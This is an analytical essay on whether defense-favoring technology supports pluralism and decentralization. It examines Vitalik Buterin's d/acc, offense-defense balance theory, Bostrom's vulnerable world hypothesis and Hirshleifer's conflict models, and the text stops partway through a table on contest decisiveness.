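# Does Defensive Technology Favor Pluralism and Decentralization?

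## What does the claim say?

A village at the head of a mountain valley, reachable only through a narrow pass, can stop a raiding party with a wall and a few dozen people. A village of the same size on an open plain is harder to defend because raiders can come from any side, so the villagers have to guard the whole perimeter. Eventually, the village on the plain will probably pay tribute to somebody stronger, look for a protector, or be absorbed into a larger state. The mountain village is more likely to keep running its own affairs.

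Many writers on war and politics generalize from contrasts of this kind. They hold that when defending is easier than attacking, small communities survive, power stays dispersed and free government does better, and that when attacking is easier, the strong absorb the weak. The most familiar examples are geographic, such as mountain passes, but technology can also make defending easier. Castle walls, trenches, encryption and, on a broad reading, vaccines all make harm harder to inflict relative to the difficulty of preventing it. Since 2023 the claim has reappeared in debates about technology policy, mainly through the essays of Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain network Ethereum. If the claim is true, people who want a plural and decentralized world have a reason to speed up defensive inventions ahead of others.

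### The offense-defense balance

"Easier" is vague, and the usual way to make it precise is to compare the resources each side needs. The offense-defense balance is the amount an attacker needs to take something, compared with the amount its holder needs to keep it. These resources include lives, time and effort, though money is the easiest to count. Political scientists who study war between states have put the question in dollars since the 1970s: when an adversary spends another dollar on forces it could attack with, must a state spend more or less than a dollar on extra defense to stay as safe as before? If less, the defense has the advantage.

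Suppose the two villages each spend 100 coins a year on guards and walls. Raiders must spend 100 coins to overcome the defenses on the plain, so the balance there is 1. Behind the pass they must spend 500, so the balance is 5. A neighboring lord with 300 coins to spend on a campaign can take the village on the plain but not the one in the mountains, although the two are equally rich and brave.

In general, if the balance is *b*, a unit that spends *d* on its defense is safe from any attacker with less than *b* × *d* to spend. (A unit is whatever people defend as a whole: a household, a village, a company's computer network, a state.) At a balance of 5, the village can hold out against anyone with less than five times what it spends on defense. A king with 2,000 coins can still take it if he thinks it is worth the money. A favorable balance helps the defender by a fixed factor, and whether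 that is enough depends on how unequal the two sides are to begin with.

A technology is defense-favoring if it makes holding cheaper relative to taking. Because the balance is a ratio, such a technology can also make attacking cheaper. Suppose a new tool halves the cost of attacking the village on the plain, from 100 coins to 50, and cuts the cost of equally good protection to a tenth, from 100 to 10. The balance rises from 1 to 5, and the village is now as well placed as the one in the mountains. So attackers' use of a technology doesn't by itself show which side it favors.

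The defensive advantage also goes to whoever holds the ground, including an invader who digs in quickly. In 1914 German armies overran part of northern France, and trenches and machine guns then made it very hard for Britain and France to push them out. Defensive technology may similarly protect a ruler from his own subjects. This is the basis of what can be called the entrenchment objection, that defense protects whoever already holds power, however they got it and however they use it.

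Scholars of war also ask whether a side gains an advantage by striking first with the forces it already has. The answer matters a great deal for how wars begin, but the cost ratio is more useful for judging whether small communities can survive in the long run.

### Buterin's version

The present form of the claim dates from November 2023, when Buterin published *My techno-optimism*. Fortune (2023) described the 10,000-word essay as a response to a similarly titled manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had called for renewed enthusiasm about technology and markets. Buterin shared much of that enthusiasm but thought the direction of progress mattered as well as its speed. He also worried that too many of the proposed remedies for dangerous technology would give a small group extreme and opaque power and trust it to use that power well.

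He called his alternative d/acc. The "acc" comes from "e/acc", or effective accelerationism, a movement to speed up nearly all technological progress. The "d" stands for defense, decentralization, democracy and differential.

Buterin argues that a world favoring defense is safer, because fewer people die and less gets destroyed. He thinks people underrate a second benefit, that such a world makes open, freedom-respecting government easier to sustain. His main example is Switzerland, where the provinces, called cantons, have a great deal of power, referendums decide major questions, and many inhabitants don't know who the president is. Buterin attributes the country's survival partly to good political strategy and partly to its mountains. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia, whose stateless peoples James C. Scott described in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, and gives the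 Eurasian steppe as the opposite case. He considers Switzerland and the island states close to ideal because they can trade easily but are hard to invade.

In this essay, Buterin uses "attack" broadly, to mean doing things against other people's interests that they feel a need to react to. He divides defense into the world of atoms and the world of bits. Defense in the world of atoms includes missile defense and resilient infrastructure at the large scale, and air filters and vaccines at the small scale. In the world of bits, he distinguishes cyber defense, where reasonable people easily agree on who the attacker is (for example, a thief emptying someone's digital wallet), from "info-defense", where they may not (for example, a misleading post).

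The cost ratio fits some of these cases better than others. It applies easily to a thief, who has a budget, but a virus spends nothing, so "offense" in a pandemic has to mean something like how far the harm spreads if nobody pays to stop it. Where people disagree about who is attacking, they will also disagree about which spending counts as defense. Buterin concedes that the boundary between offense and defense is blurry, but compares it with "freedom", a word that stays useful even though people dispute what it includes. A blurry boundary seems acceptable for deciding which research to fund. It is more of a problem for a general claim about politics, because nobody can check such a claim without first deciding which cases count as offense and which as defense.

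### What the idea borrows, and what it adds

Buterin traces the practice of promoting defense-favoring technologies and discouraging offense-favoring ones to the literature of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In that literature, the practice is called differential technology development. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, use low-emission energy as an example of how the relative timing of inventions can limit a social harm. They propose looking for similar opportunities elsewhere by identifying a specific risk, then delaying or halting the technologies that raise it and bringing forward the ones that lower it.

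Anders Sandberg, a co-author of that paper, credits the philosopher Nick Bostrom with first articulating the concept. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg also sorts the helpful technologies by how they work. Safety technologies, such as locks that guard nuclear weapons against misuse, modify the dangerous thing itself. Defensive technologies, such as seat belts, limit the damage without changing the dangerous thing. Substitutes, such as clean energy in place of fossil fuel, do the same job with less risk.

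The definition covers only risk and timing. It doesn't specify who should govern or how many independent communities there should be, so a world government or a dictator could follow the principle. The earliest forerunners Sandberg finds are the Mohists, followers of the thinker Mo Zi in China's Warring States era. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors and taught defensive warfare to threatened cities, hoping to make aggressive war impractical. They were committed to a social order that was peaceful and harmonious but also authoritarian. The political half of d/acc therefore needs a separate argument, because it isn't part of the borrowed idea.

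Buterin stated that half of the claim most firmly in his January 2025 follow-up essay, *d/acc*. He wants to shift the balance toward defense without handing more power to central authorities, and he sees an "inherent tie" between these two goals. He argues that decentralized, democratic or liberal political structures do best when defense is easy, and he expects a period of general war followed by rule by the strongest when it is hard.

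Buterin also considers people who accept only part of the program. Those who want decentralized progress but neglect defense leave an opening for a strongman, who can pose as everyone's protector and then hold power permanently. Those who want defense but accept central control may end up with something like the "freedom tag", a hypothetical device that everyone would wear and that would upload video and audio for machines to interpret. He replies that the danger often comes from the central authority itself. Those who want defense and decentralization but would slow technology down give up large benefits and lose ground to anyone who ignores the slowdown.

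The freedom tag is hard to reconcile with the word "inherent". Universal surveillance would be defensive in the ordinary sense, since it would make many attacks harder, but it would also concentrate power to an extreme degree. If easier defense automatically dispersed power, d/acc would not need decentralization as a separate requirement. Buterin evidently does not expect it to. According to ForkLog's *Buterin Proposes 'Adversarial Interoperability' Strategy to Combat Monopolies*, his later essay "Balance of power" treats protection against concentrated power as a key factor in safe technological progress in its own right.

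A weaker reading of the link is more plausible and probably closer to what he means. On this reading, a free community does better where defense is easy than it would where defense is hard. But an autocracy also does better where defense is easy. Easy defense favors freedom only if it helps free communities *more* than it helps their unfree neighbors, and comparing how free communities do under easy and hard defense cannot show that.

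### Three different outcomes

"Pluralism and decentralization" also covers several results that need not arrive together.

One is a larger number of independent units. The cost ratio directly affects this, since it kept the lord with 300 coins out of the mountain village. But a unit can survive and still lose influence. In a speculative appendix on competition in the far future, Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) considers people who devote some of their resources to unproductive "hobbies". If property rights were almost perfectly enforceable, these people would survive, but they would own a shrinking share of everything as more productive types expanded. A well-defended village in a growing world could likewise remain independent but become steadily less important.

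Another is a more even spread of power inside each unit, both over decisions and over the means of force. Cantons and referendums are examples. A mountain pass can help explain why a foreign army failed to conquer the Swiss, but we need a further argument to explain why they vote so often. Power can also be widely shared where there is only one unit. The same appendix in *Existential Risks* describes a "singleton", a world with a single independent agent at the highest level of organization, and notes that it could be a democratic world government with a great variety of groups and individuals inside it. Such a world would have no independent states, but it might still be a decent place for minorities.

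The remaining outcome is continued openness to change, meaning that people can still replace rulers, redraw borders, drop old customs and try new techniques. Buterin clearly wants this, since the "acc" in d/acc stands for acceleration, but it is unclear whether defense provides it. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2023) welcomed the 2023 essay as a thoughtful account of what taking differential technology development seriously would involve. He also wondered, in a single line that he did not develop, how innovation and creativity trade off against defense. The worry grows if one takes Buterin's broad definition of attack literally, because a newcomer with a better product or idea acts against somebody's interests, and that person usually feels a need to react. Defenses that stopped every attack in this sense would also stop a good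 deal of progress.

A world can have the first of these outcomes without the other two. Imagine ten valleys, each with one pass and one castle, held by a single family and its armed retainers. Any lord who took his neighbor's castle would lose more than he gained, so the valleys stay independent, each with its own dialect and laws. Inside each valley the family owns the mill and judges the disputes, and no peasant has a weapon that could breach the gate. The lords forbid anything that might upset the arrangement, such as a market town with its own charter. A century later, the same ten families are in charge. This world is pluralistic in that it has ten independent units, but power inside each valley is as concentrated as ever and nothing has changed, partly because the walls that kept the valleys independent also helped protect the families' rule.

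Feudal Europe was messier than this and changed more, but the resemblance is close enough that Buterin, in *d/acc*, excludes the feudal model by name. He wants defense as in Switzerland and Zomia, "not like the lords and castles of medieval feudalism". He does not explain there what separates them, and ease of defense cannot be the difference, since the lords had it too. Each of the three outcomes therefore needs its own test against models of conflict, the history of terrain and weapons, and the defensive technologies now in use.

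## Why would strong defenses protect small actors?

Supporters have four main reasons for expecting easy defense to preserve pluralism, and they often mix them together. A community that can withstand attack doesn't have to obey anyone. People who can protect themselves don't need a strong ruler to do it for them. Good technical protection makes surveillance and compulsion less necessary. And states that feel safe are more likely to leave their neighbors alone. Each reason has its own premises, so one could be wrong without the others being wrong. But they all assume that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones, and that an adequate defense exists against the threats that matter most.

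### Refusal

The simplest argument concerns small actors, meaning units with far fewer resources than those that might attack them.

1. To make a community obey, a stronger power has to take what the community holds, or credibly threaten to take it.
2. Where technology or terrain favors defense, taking costs the stronger power several times what holding costs the community.
3. If that cost is more than the stronger power can spend, or more than the prize is worth to it, the threat is empty.
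4. The community can therefore refuse to pay tribute, change its laws or merge with its neighbor.

Jervis (1978), in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, applied this reasoning to states. He wrote that when defense dominates, weak states can hold off strong ones or make conquest too difficult to be worth it, and he compared the fortifications of some periods to the .45-caliber pistol of the American West. He also argued that the easier a state is to destroy, the more reason it has to join a larger and safer unit, and that when conquest pays, rulers consolidate power at home, for instance by destroying the feudal barons. On this account, easy attack reduces both the number of states and the spread of power within them. George Quester's *Offense and Defense in the International System* (1977), a history of the offense-defense balance, likewise associated offense with war and empire, and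 defense with independence and peace.

Step 3 contains two protections, and a small actor benefits more from the one that depends on how much a conqueror would gain. Suppose that, over the period a conqueror cares about, a village spends 5 percent of its income on defense, and he could extract 20 percent of that income if he won. At a balance of *b*, he has to spend *b* × 5 percent of the village's income to take it, so conquest loses money once *b* is above 4. This threshold doesn't depend on the village's size, because a hamlet can afford less defense than a town but is also worth less to a conqueror. The protection disappears if he wants the place for something other than its income, such as to control the road that runs through it or to make its defeat a warning to others.

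Small units also pay more to wall the same area. If four equal square villages stand two by two and each builds its own wall, they need sixteen sides of wall in total. One wall around all four needs eight. Neighbors who could each defend themselves alone may still merge to save money, so strong defense removes only one of the pressures toward larger units.

The weakest step is probably the assumption that a stronger power has to attack to get its way. It can also close a market, cut off a water supply or stop selling grain. Jervis noted that if states couldn't use force, they would have fewer reasons to hold back from other kinds of pressure, though he thought these could seldom threaten the vital interests of a major state. A mountain village that buys all its salt from the plain is more vulnerable. This may be why Buterin counts self-sufficiency as a kind of defense. In a 2024 interview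 with the podcast 80,000 Hours, he praised the satellite internet service Starlink for keeping people connected without much local infrastructure, and asked whether villages could have something similar for electricity, food and vaccines.

### No need for a protector

Another argument is about what people will accept from those who keep them safe.

1. People will give up a good deal of freedom to avoid robbery, death or conquest.
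2. Where attack is easy, they can't buy safety individually or in small groups. Only somebody stronger than every likely attacker can supply it.
3. Whoever supplies it can charge for it in obedience, and is hard to dismiss because he controls the weapons.
4. Where defense is easy, people can supply their own safety, so a would-be ruler has less to offer them.

The seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes reasoned similarly. He argued that people without a government would accept a sovereign because anyone could kill anyone else. Jervis suggested that relations between states are less brutal than the lawless life Hobbes described partly because a state is much harder to destroy than a person is to kill. This difference might also help explain why states have never accepted a common ruler, though distance and rivalry could explain that too.

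Buterin's version of the argument, in *d/acc*, is about the strongman who poses as everyone's protector. It supports the claim only if people can operate the defense themselves. A household can install a lock, but a missile shield requires somebody to tax, organize and command the people who build it. A defense that works only at the scale of a whole country gives its operator the same bargaining position that step 3 describes. A ruler who can no longer justify his position by offering protection may also keep it by providing other services, such as courts and irrigation, or by using force. The entrenchment objection is about whether easy defense helps him do that.

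Strong defenses also hinder protectors whom small actors *want*. After the First World War, France promised to defend its allies in Eastern Europe, but Jervis points out that it could keep that promise only by attacking Germany. By 1939, the French and British expected any offensive in the west to end in deadlock, and their armies took up defensive positions. They never seriously considered attacking while German forces were busy in Poland, although this might have succeeded. Belief in the defense made France feel safer but made its guarantee to Poland nearly worthless. Easy defense therefore mainly helps small actors who can hold their own ground, and it may hurt those who depend on rescue.

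### Less policing

Buterin's examples from public health and computing suggest a different benefit, one that doesn't involve armies.

1. A society can limit the harm from a dangerous act by preventing people from committing it, or by making it less harmful when they do.
2. Prevention means watching, identifying and restraining people, most of whom would never have done anything wrong.
3. Technology that makes the act less harmful reduces what the society gains from all this watching and restraining.
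4. Governments then have less reason to do it, and the public has less reason to put up with it.

Buterin argues that secure software gives governments less reason to invade people's privacy or strike dubious diplomatic deals to catch individual hackers. Fast vaccines make it less important to go after people who spread a disease, and tools that detect scams and falsehoods make fights over censorship less heated. He also gives examples of weak defenses leading to central control. Spam made it very hard to run an independent email server, so a few large providers now handle most email. Many websites block privacy tools or demand a login because they have no better way to keep out abusive traffic.

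His pandemic example shows how strong defenses must be for the argument to hold. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he imagined the release of an airborne pathogen that kills 45 percent of the people it infects. Each infected person would infect 18 others if nobody took precautions. He thought that air filters or ultraviolet light in every room could cut that number to 9 or lower without anyone changing their behavior, and that such preparations could be made without coercion, for perhaps $5 billion of public money.

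An outbreak shrinks only when each case infects, on average, fewer than one other person. If each case would otherwise infect *R* people, a vaccine that blocks infection completely has to reach a share of 1 − 1/*R* of the population. Air filters that halved *R* from 18 to 9 would lower that share only from 94 to 89 percent, so a government would still have nearly all its reasons to mandate vaccination. For a less contagious disease with an *R* of 1.8, the same filters would bring *R* down to 0.9, and the outbreak would die out without a mandate. Defense removes the case for policing when it gets the harm below a threshold, and a large improvement that stops short of the threshold may change policy very little.

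Buterin combines several defenses for this reason. *d/acc* opens with a scene set in 2042, in which passive filtering has already greatly reduced transmission. Pocket devices detect the new virus in the air, and 60 percent of people follow simple advice about masks and staying home. Together these measures push the reproduction number below one. The scene also depends on thousands of devices reporting on the air around their owners, which could easily become the kind of surveillance system the defense was supposed to replace. Buterin therefore specifies cryptographic methods that let people contribute data without exposing it.

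Step 4 is a claim about governments' motives, and no technology can guarantee that it holds. A government that watches its citizens because it fears disease may stop when the disease is under control, but controlling the disease gives it no reason to stop if it fears the citizens themselves.

### Less fear

The remaining argument comes from the study of relations between states, and its central idea is the security dilemma. Jervis defines this as the problem that many of the ways a state tries to make itself safer make other states less safe. A householder can put bars on the windows without making the neighbors less safe. But the large navy that Britain needed before 1914 to protect its shipping could also threaten German trade and colonies, whatever the British intended.

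1. No authority above states can guarantee their safety, so each has to provide its own.
2. If the forces that protect a state can also attack, its preparations endanger its neighbors. They arm in turn, seize buffer territory or strike first.
3. If defense is cheaper than attack, or if protective forces are useless for attacking, a state can become safe while taking little or no safety from anyone else.
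4. States that want only to keep what they have can then stop arming, expanding and interfering with each other.

An arms race fades out in such a world because each response costs less than the spending that prompted it. Suppose one state adds 100 coins' worth of forces that could attack. At a balance of 5, its neighbor can restore its safety by spending 20. If that worries the first state, it spends another 4, the neighbor spends 0.8, and total spending levels off at about 125 coins. At a balance of one-half, the neighbor needs 200 coins to answer the 100, the reply to that costs 400, and the race has no natural stopping point.

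Safe states can also tolerate different kinds of government around them, and this part of the argument is the closest to pluralism. Jervis compares Britain and Austria after the Napoleonic Wars. Britain was an island with a stable government, and revolutions abroad posed little danger to it. Austria had strong neighbors on all sides, and a democratic or nationalist revolution next door might spread. Austria's foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal affairs of smaller states, and Austria wanted the great powers to regulate most disputes together. Britain rejected the doctrine and preferred a looser system. This is only one pair of cases, and the two countries differed in many other ways, but it shows how vulnerability could lead a state to demand central control over others.

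The argument that strong defenses protect small actors depends on several conditions. Jervis limits his strongest conclusion, that aggression becomes next to impossible, to states of roughly equal size. He adds that a state whose safety comes from being far more powerful than the rest can use that safety to exploit them. Other things being equal, he also expects a world of small states to suffer more from the lack of a common authority than a world of large ones, because small states are easier to destroy. Favoring many small units therefore makes peace less likely, unless defense is strong enough to make up for their size.

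Leaders also have to know which side has the advantage. Before 1914, European governments wrongly expected attackers to win quickly and easily, so each feared moving second. In the 1930s, Britain and France expected the defense to keep dominating, so they relaxed, while Germany, dissatisfied with its position, looked for ways around the stalemate.

A more recent model, in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* (Trager 2024), suggests that a shift toward defense can leave states worse off before it leaves them better off. In the model, two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because a small army is then enough to deter the other side. They do worse when offense has a large advantage, because war is likely, though the wars tend to be smaller, shorter and less destructive. They do worst in between, where they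 need big armies to keep the peace and fight long, destructive wars when deterrence fails. If this is right, a world that strongly favors attackers would have to pass through this middle range to become safer, and a program that improved defense only halfway could leave everyone poorer and no safer. But the model measures the welfare of states, and a longer, more destructive war may still leave more of them independent than a quick conquest would.

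### Can anyone tell defense from offense?

Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum on a possible railway to Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. According to the memorandum, Britain would gain a defensive advantage if it built the line while Russia did nothing, but Russia would gain an *offensive* one if it built a line to the same place while Britain did nothing. The rails would have been much the same, so whether they were defensive or offensive depended on their owner's position and supposed intentions.

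Jack Levy's *The Offensive/Defensive Balance of Military Technology* (1984) found that writers used the term "offensive/defensive balance" for several different things, including how easily armies conquer territory, what their weapons are like, what an attacker must spend to overcome a defender, and how much either side gains by striking first. They also often classified the same historical periods differently. Levy concluded that the concept was too vague to support the theories built on it.

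Keir Lieber's *Grasping the Technological Peace* (2000) tested a simple rule from the literature, that inventions that improve mobility favor attackers and inventions that improve firepower favor defenders. The rule did poorly. Railways moved a defender's reserves at least as well as an invader's armies, and tanks helped armies both launch and stop offensives. Lieber thought observers credited technology with results that owed more to strategy and political aims.

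Rebecca Slayton's *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) argued that cyberspace as a whole has no such balance, because costs depend on the skill, organization and goals of two particular opponents. She estimated that Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged equipment in Iran's nuclear program, very probably cost the attackers much more than the defenders, contrary to the common view that cyberattacks are cheap. She also judged that both sides valued their goals so far above these costs that the costs may hardly have affected their decisions. This counts against the refusal argument, which expects high costs to deter attackers.

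*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) similarly concludes that a single definition of the balance is probably neither feasible nor desirable, since the term might refer to the likelihood of attack, the extent of the damage, vulnerability to coercion or plain difficulty. But the paper holds that even without a single definition, people can still try to push the balance further toward defense, wherever it now lies.

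Another problem is that shields can make attack safer. The naval agreements of 1922 restricted fortifications to keep the peace, even though fortifications are about as defensive as any military technology. Japan accepted a navy three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its Pacific islands. Jervis explains that an invulnerable base in the Philippines would have let American ships cut Japan's supply routes. A missile shield could likewise protect a nuclear power from retaliation after it struck first. A vaccine could also make attack safer if a government secretly immunized its own population and then released the disease.

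Information is also hard to classify. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) discusses a contrast drawn by the legal scholar Peter Swire. Publishing software code tends to help defenders, because attackers would find many of the flaws anyway and other programmers can help fix them. Publishing a minefield's location helps only the attacker, because outsiders can teach little to the army that laid it. So the openness Buterin recommends for vaccines and security software is good defensive practice in some fields but would be foolish in others.

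Railways, navies and forts are hard cases, but they are also central to the history of war. This makes Buterin's reply to such doubts, that a principle can survive some ambiguity at the edges, less convincing. Experts can remain unsure whether equipment favors offense or defense even after a war has tested it. After the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, early analyses suggested that $20,000 missiles had restored the defense's advantage over half-million-dollar tanks. Jervis reported that later studies had cast doubt on this, and he declined to say which view was right.

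His reply is stronger outside conventional war. An air filter in a school is useless for attacking anyone, and repairing a flaw in a widely used program protects every user at once. Sorting technologies as offensive or defensive works best in a particular setting, where people can ask who will have the technology, against whom, and whether they can carry it forward into an attack. The answers give little support to broad claims about whether an entire age, or a technology as general as artificial intelligence, favors defense.

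### Is an adequate defense always possible?

Even if people could classify every technology correctly, some attacks might still have no affordable defense. Bostrom explores this possibility in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) by comparing invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of the balls so far have been white (beneficial) or gray (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, and nobody knows how to uninvent a technology.

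Bostrom hypothesizes that continued technological development will at some point produce capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless civilization leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably prevent individuals or small groups from doing things that nearly everyone opposes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people have a wide range of motives, including, in a few cases, a wish to destroy. He defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world output lasting over a decade.

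One of Nick Bostrom's examples is "easy nukes", a hypothetical in which people can make nuclear bombs at home from common materials. Real nuclear weapons require rare materials and large facilities, but physicists in the 1930s could not have known that they would. If bombs had been easy to make, somebody would have used one, and then somebody else, even if nearly everyone were harmless. If a million people each have an independent one-in-a-million chance per year of setting off such a weapon, the chance that at least one does so within a year is about 63 percent.

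Bostrom considers remedies such as slowing down dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, but for the hardest cases he proposes extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. The "freedom tag" that Buterin criticizes comes from this paper, where it illustrates how far such policing might have to go. Bostrom presents the danger as a reason for these powers, to be weighed against their risks, and does not claim to have shown that the world should adopt them.

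A post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, uses this worry to argue against d/acc. Its author expects advanced AI to make highly destructive weapons cheap, and the AI itself to become cheaper to train every year. The post argues that deterrence by threat of retaliation breaks down as the number of armed actors grows, which leaves only preventing the spread of the weapons, and that this requires a central authority with a lasting advantage over everyone else. A single cheap weapon with no defense against it would defeat the plan to distribute technology widely, even if the plan handled many other dangers well.

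The post gives several reasons to expect such weapons. An attacker can release two pandemics at once to overwhelm defenses built for one. Interceptors that cost hundreds of billions of dollars fail if the enemy builds more missiles, or ships a bomb in a container to a port near Washington. The post also claims that defense spending must grow exponentially with the number of threats, which seems too strong. Preparing for twice as many threats should cost about twice as much, or less where one measure, such as clean air, works against many of them. But the argument still holds, because a defender has to pay to prepare for many threats, while an attacker has to pay for only one attack.

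Other writers on AI share parts of this view. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) notes that cures take far longer to develop than pathogens take to spread, and that the United States tried during the Cold War to build a complete shield against nuclear missiles but found it unfeasible. It recommends spreading technologies that favor defense as widely as possible and restricting those that favor catastrophic offense. *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds that exploiting one weakness usually takes less coordination than protecting everything.

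Having better technology than the attacker does not always help, either. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) notes that a very capable system for predicting protein structures might fail to find a cure for a toxin that someone developed with a weaker one. The defender's lead may also vanish if a field approaches the limit of possible performance. The outcome then depends on whether the capability inherently favors attack.

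In the 80,000 Hours interview, the host raised a similar objection from the computer scientist Wei Dai, who argued that AI would speed up research in every direction and that just one that favored offense might be enough for disaster. Buterin replied that domains that favor defense can compensate for one that favors attackers. Cannons defeated castles, he said, yet it isn't clear that warfare as a whole favors attackers more than it did a thousand years ago. He was less confident about the transition period, when a sudden jump in technology can upset arrangements that depended on the old balance.

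A strong defense can compensate for weak ones when an attacker must get past all of them. If there are three independent barriers and each fails 10 percent of the time, the attack succeeds once in a thousand attempts, and strengthening any one barrier makes up for weakness in the others. If the attacker can instead try three independent routes that each work 10 percent of the time, at least one succeeds in 27 percent of cases, and perfecting the defense of one route leaves the other two open. Buterin gives the example of secure software, which helps against an AI system that must hack into other machines before it can do harm, but it does nothing against someone who can make a pathogen without hacking anything.

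The cannon example has another weakness as an argument about small actors, because the trenches of 1914 did not help a lord who had already lost his castle to artillery. Offense and defense can look balanced when averaged over many domains and centuries, even as particular communities disappear.

Buterin would still accept a form of central control in some circumstances. He writes in *d/acc* that if he became convinced that AI needed something stronger than legal liability, he would favor the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips might run only with weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one of them without military ties, and the signatures would authorize all the chips or none. He regards this as a temporary measure to allow more time to prepare defenses. It is much milder than a permanent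 monopoly, but it implies that decentralized defense might not be ready in time for every threat.

Central control also assumes, without proof, that the controllers will behave tolerably. The LessWrong author thinks they probably would, because in a very rich world, keeping everyone comfortable would cost a tiny fraction of total output, so a few mildly altruistic rulers would be enough. A commenter on the post answers that many people also have an urge to dominate, often stronger than their altruism, and that those at the mercy of the powerful have rarely fared well. The commenter doubts that a small group could defeat the strongest powers, but thinks it good that such a group could hurt them. The commenter argues that peasants became politically important when they could learn to shoot a knight, so cheap offensive weapons are what protect ordinary people. Carroll Quigley's theory of cheap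 and expensive weapons starts from a similar idea.

The nuclear case gives this reply some support among states. No adequate defense exists against a large nuclear attack, but Jervis argues that the threat of retaliation has much the same effect as a dominant defense, because attacking makes no sense and security is relatively cheap. That threat may let a few governments live with a weapon they cannot defend against if they can all identify an attacker, but it could not do the same for a million anonymous individuals. The protection also goes to those who hold the weapon. North Korea's bombs shield its government from foreign powers, but its citizens have nothing comparable to use against that government.

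The possibility of a black ball therefore limits the claim without refuting it. An imperfect defense against ordinary conquest, theft or disease can still preserve a great deal of independence. But partial protection could be worth very little against a weapon that needs to succeed only once, and the choice may then be between prevention by some authority and disaster. It is unknown how many technologies belong in that category.

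### What evidence has to decide

Reasoning alone can't establish several of the premises in these arguments. History and data have to answer the following questions:

- Have communities with good natural or built defenses stayed independent more often than comparable communities without them?
- How large must the defensive advantage be to offset the differences in wealth and population that actually occur?
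- Can small actors afford and operate the defenses themselves, or do they need a state or a large company to do it?
- When people need less protection, do rulers lose power, or do they keep it by other means?
- Do governments give up surveillance and mandates once technical protection has made them unnecessary?
- Do states that are hard to conquer arm less and interfere less, even when they are much stronger than their neighbors?

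## What do mathematical models of conflict predict?

Economists and political scientists have built simple models of conflict that help calculate how large a defensive advantage must be to offset a gap in wealth. The models also separate two things people may mean by "strong defenses": that outspending an opponent brings little gain, or that whoever already holds something is hard to dislodge. These have very different effects on the distribution of power.

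### How effort turns into success

The cost ratio treats the outcome of a fight as certain. A lord with 300 coins always fails at the mountain pass, and a king with 2,000 always gets through. Economists usually prefer a contest success function, a formula that calculates each side's chance of winning from the effort both sides put in. If the sides can divide the prize, as they can with land, the same number can represent each side's share.

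The most common version comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who used it to study rent-seeking, meaning the resources people spend to win favors such as a monopoly license. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, pointed out that the same idea covers wars, lawsuits, strikes and election campaigns. If the two sides put in efforts F₁ and F₂, the first side's chance of success is

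p₁ = F₁ᵐ / (F₁ᵐ + F₂ᵐ)

The exponent *m* is the decisiveness of the contest, or how strongly an advantage in fighting effort turns into an advantage in what is won. Sides that put in equal effort each win 50 percent of the time, whatever *m* is. A side that puts in twice its opponent's effort wins 59 percent of the time if *m* is 0.5, 67 percent if it is 1, 80 percent if it is 2, and 99.9 percent if it is 10. As *m* grows without limit, the larger force becomes certain to win. Hirshleifer notes that this extreme case matches Frederick Lanchester's 1916 combat equations.

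Under this formula, a side that puts in nothing loses everything, even to an opponent who puts in next to nothing. Peace can therefore never last between two self-interested rivals, since either could take the whole prize with a token force, and giving in without a fight is never the best choice. In reality, peace sometimes lasts and some sides do give in without a fight, so Hirshleifer proposed an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two efforts instead of their ratio. A side that doesn't fight then still keeps something, because even an unopposed victor has to find the spoils and carry them off. In one of his examples, the prize is worth 400 to one side and 100 to the other. The first side spends about 66 on fighting, and the second spends nothing but still keeps 6.7 percent of the prize.

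Hirshleifer thought the ratio version suited a near-ideal battlefield, where the ground is uniform and everyone is well informed. He thought the difference version suited places with refuges, where the victor gets tired or distracted. The mountain village seems to fit the second case, which suggests that rough terrain can help weak communities keep part of what they had even when they lose.

### When can rivals coexist?

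*Anarchy and Its Breakdown* (Hirshleifer, 1995) uses decisiveness to work out when independent rivals can continue to coexist. Hirshleifer defines anarchy as a situation in which rivals are free to take resources from one another and guard their own, with no higher authority to set the rules. His examples include gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, miners and claim jumpers in the California gold rush, territorial animals, and states competing for the world's resources. Tribes and states have laws inside their borders but mostly deal with one another under anarchy, so an anarchy that lasts is a form of pluralism.

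Each rival in the model controls part of a common stock of resources and splits that part between production, which gives it an income, and fighting, which determines how much of the stock it will control. The arrangement can last only if decisiveness is low enough (*m* below 1 in the basic model) and every rival's income stays above the minimum it needs to survive.

A little arithmetic shows where the first condition comes from. The numbers are an illustration, not an estimate of any real conflict. Suppose two rivals devote the same fraction of their resources to fighting, and whatever they win becomes their resources for the next round. If one starts with *r* times as much as the other, it also fights *r* times as hard, so after one round it has *r*ᵐ times as much. Starting from a ratio of 2 to 1:

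| Decisiveness | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *m* = 0.5 | 1.41 | 1.19 | 1.09 |
| *m* = 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| *m* = 2 | 4 | 16 | 256 |

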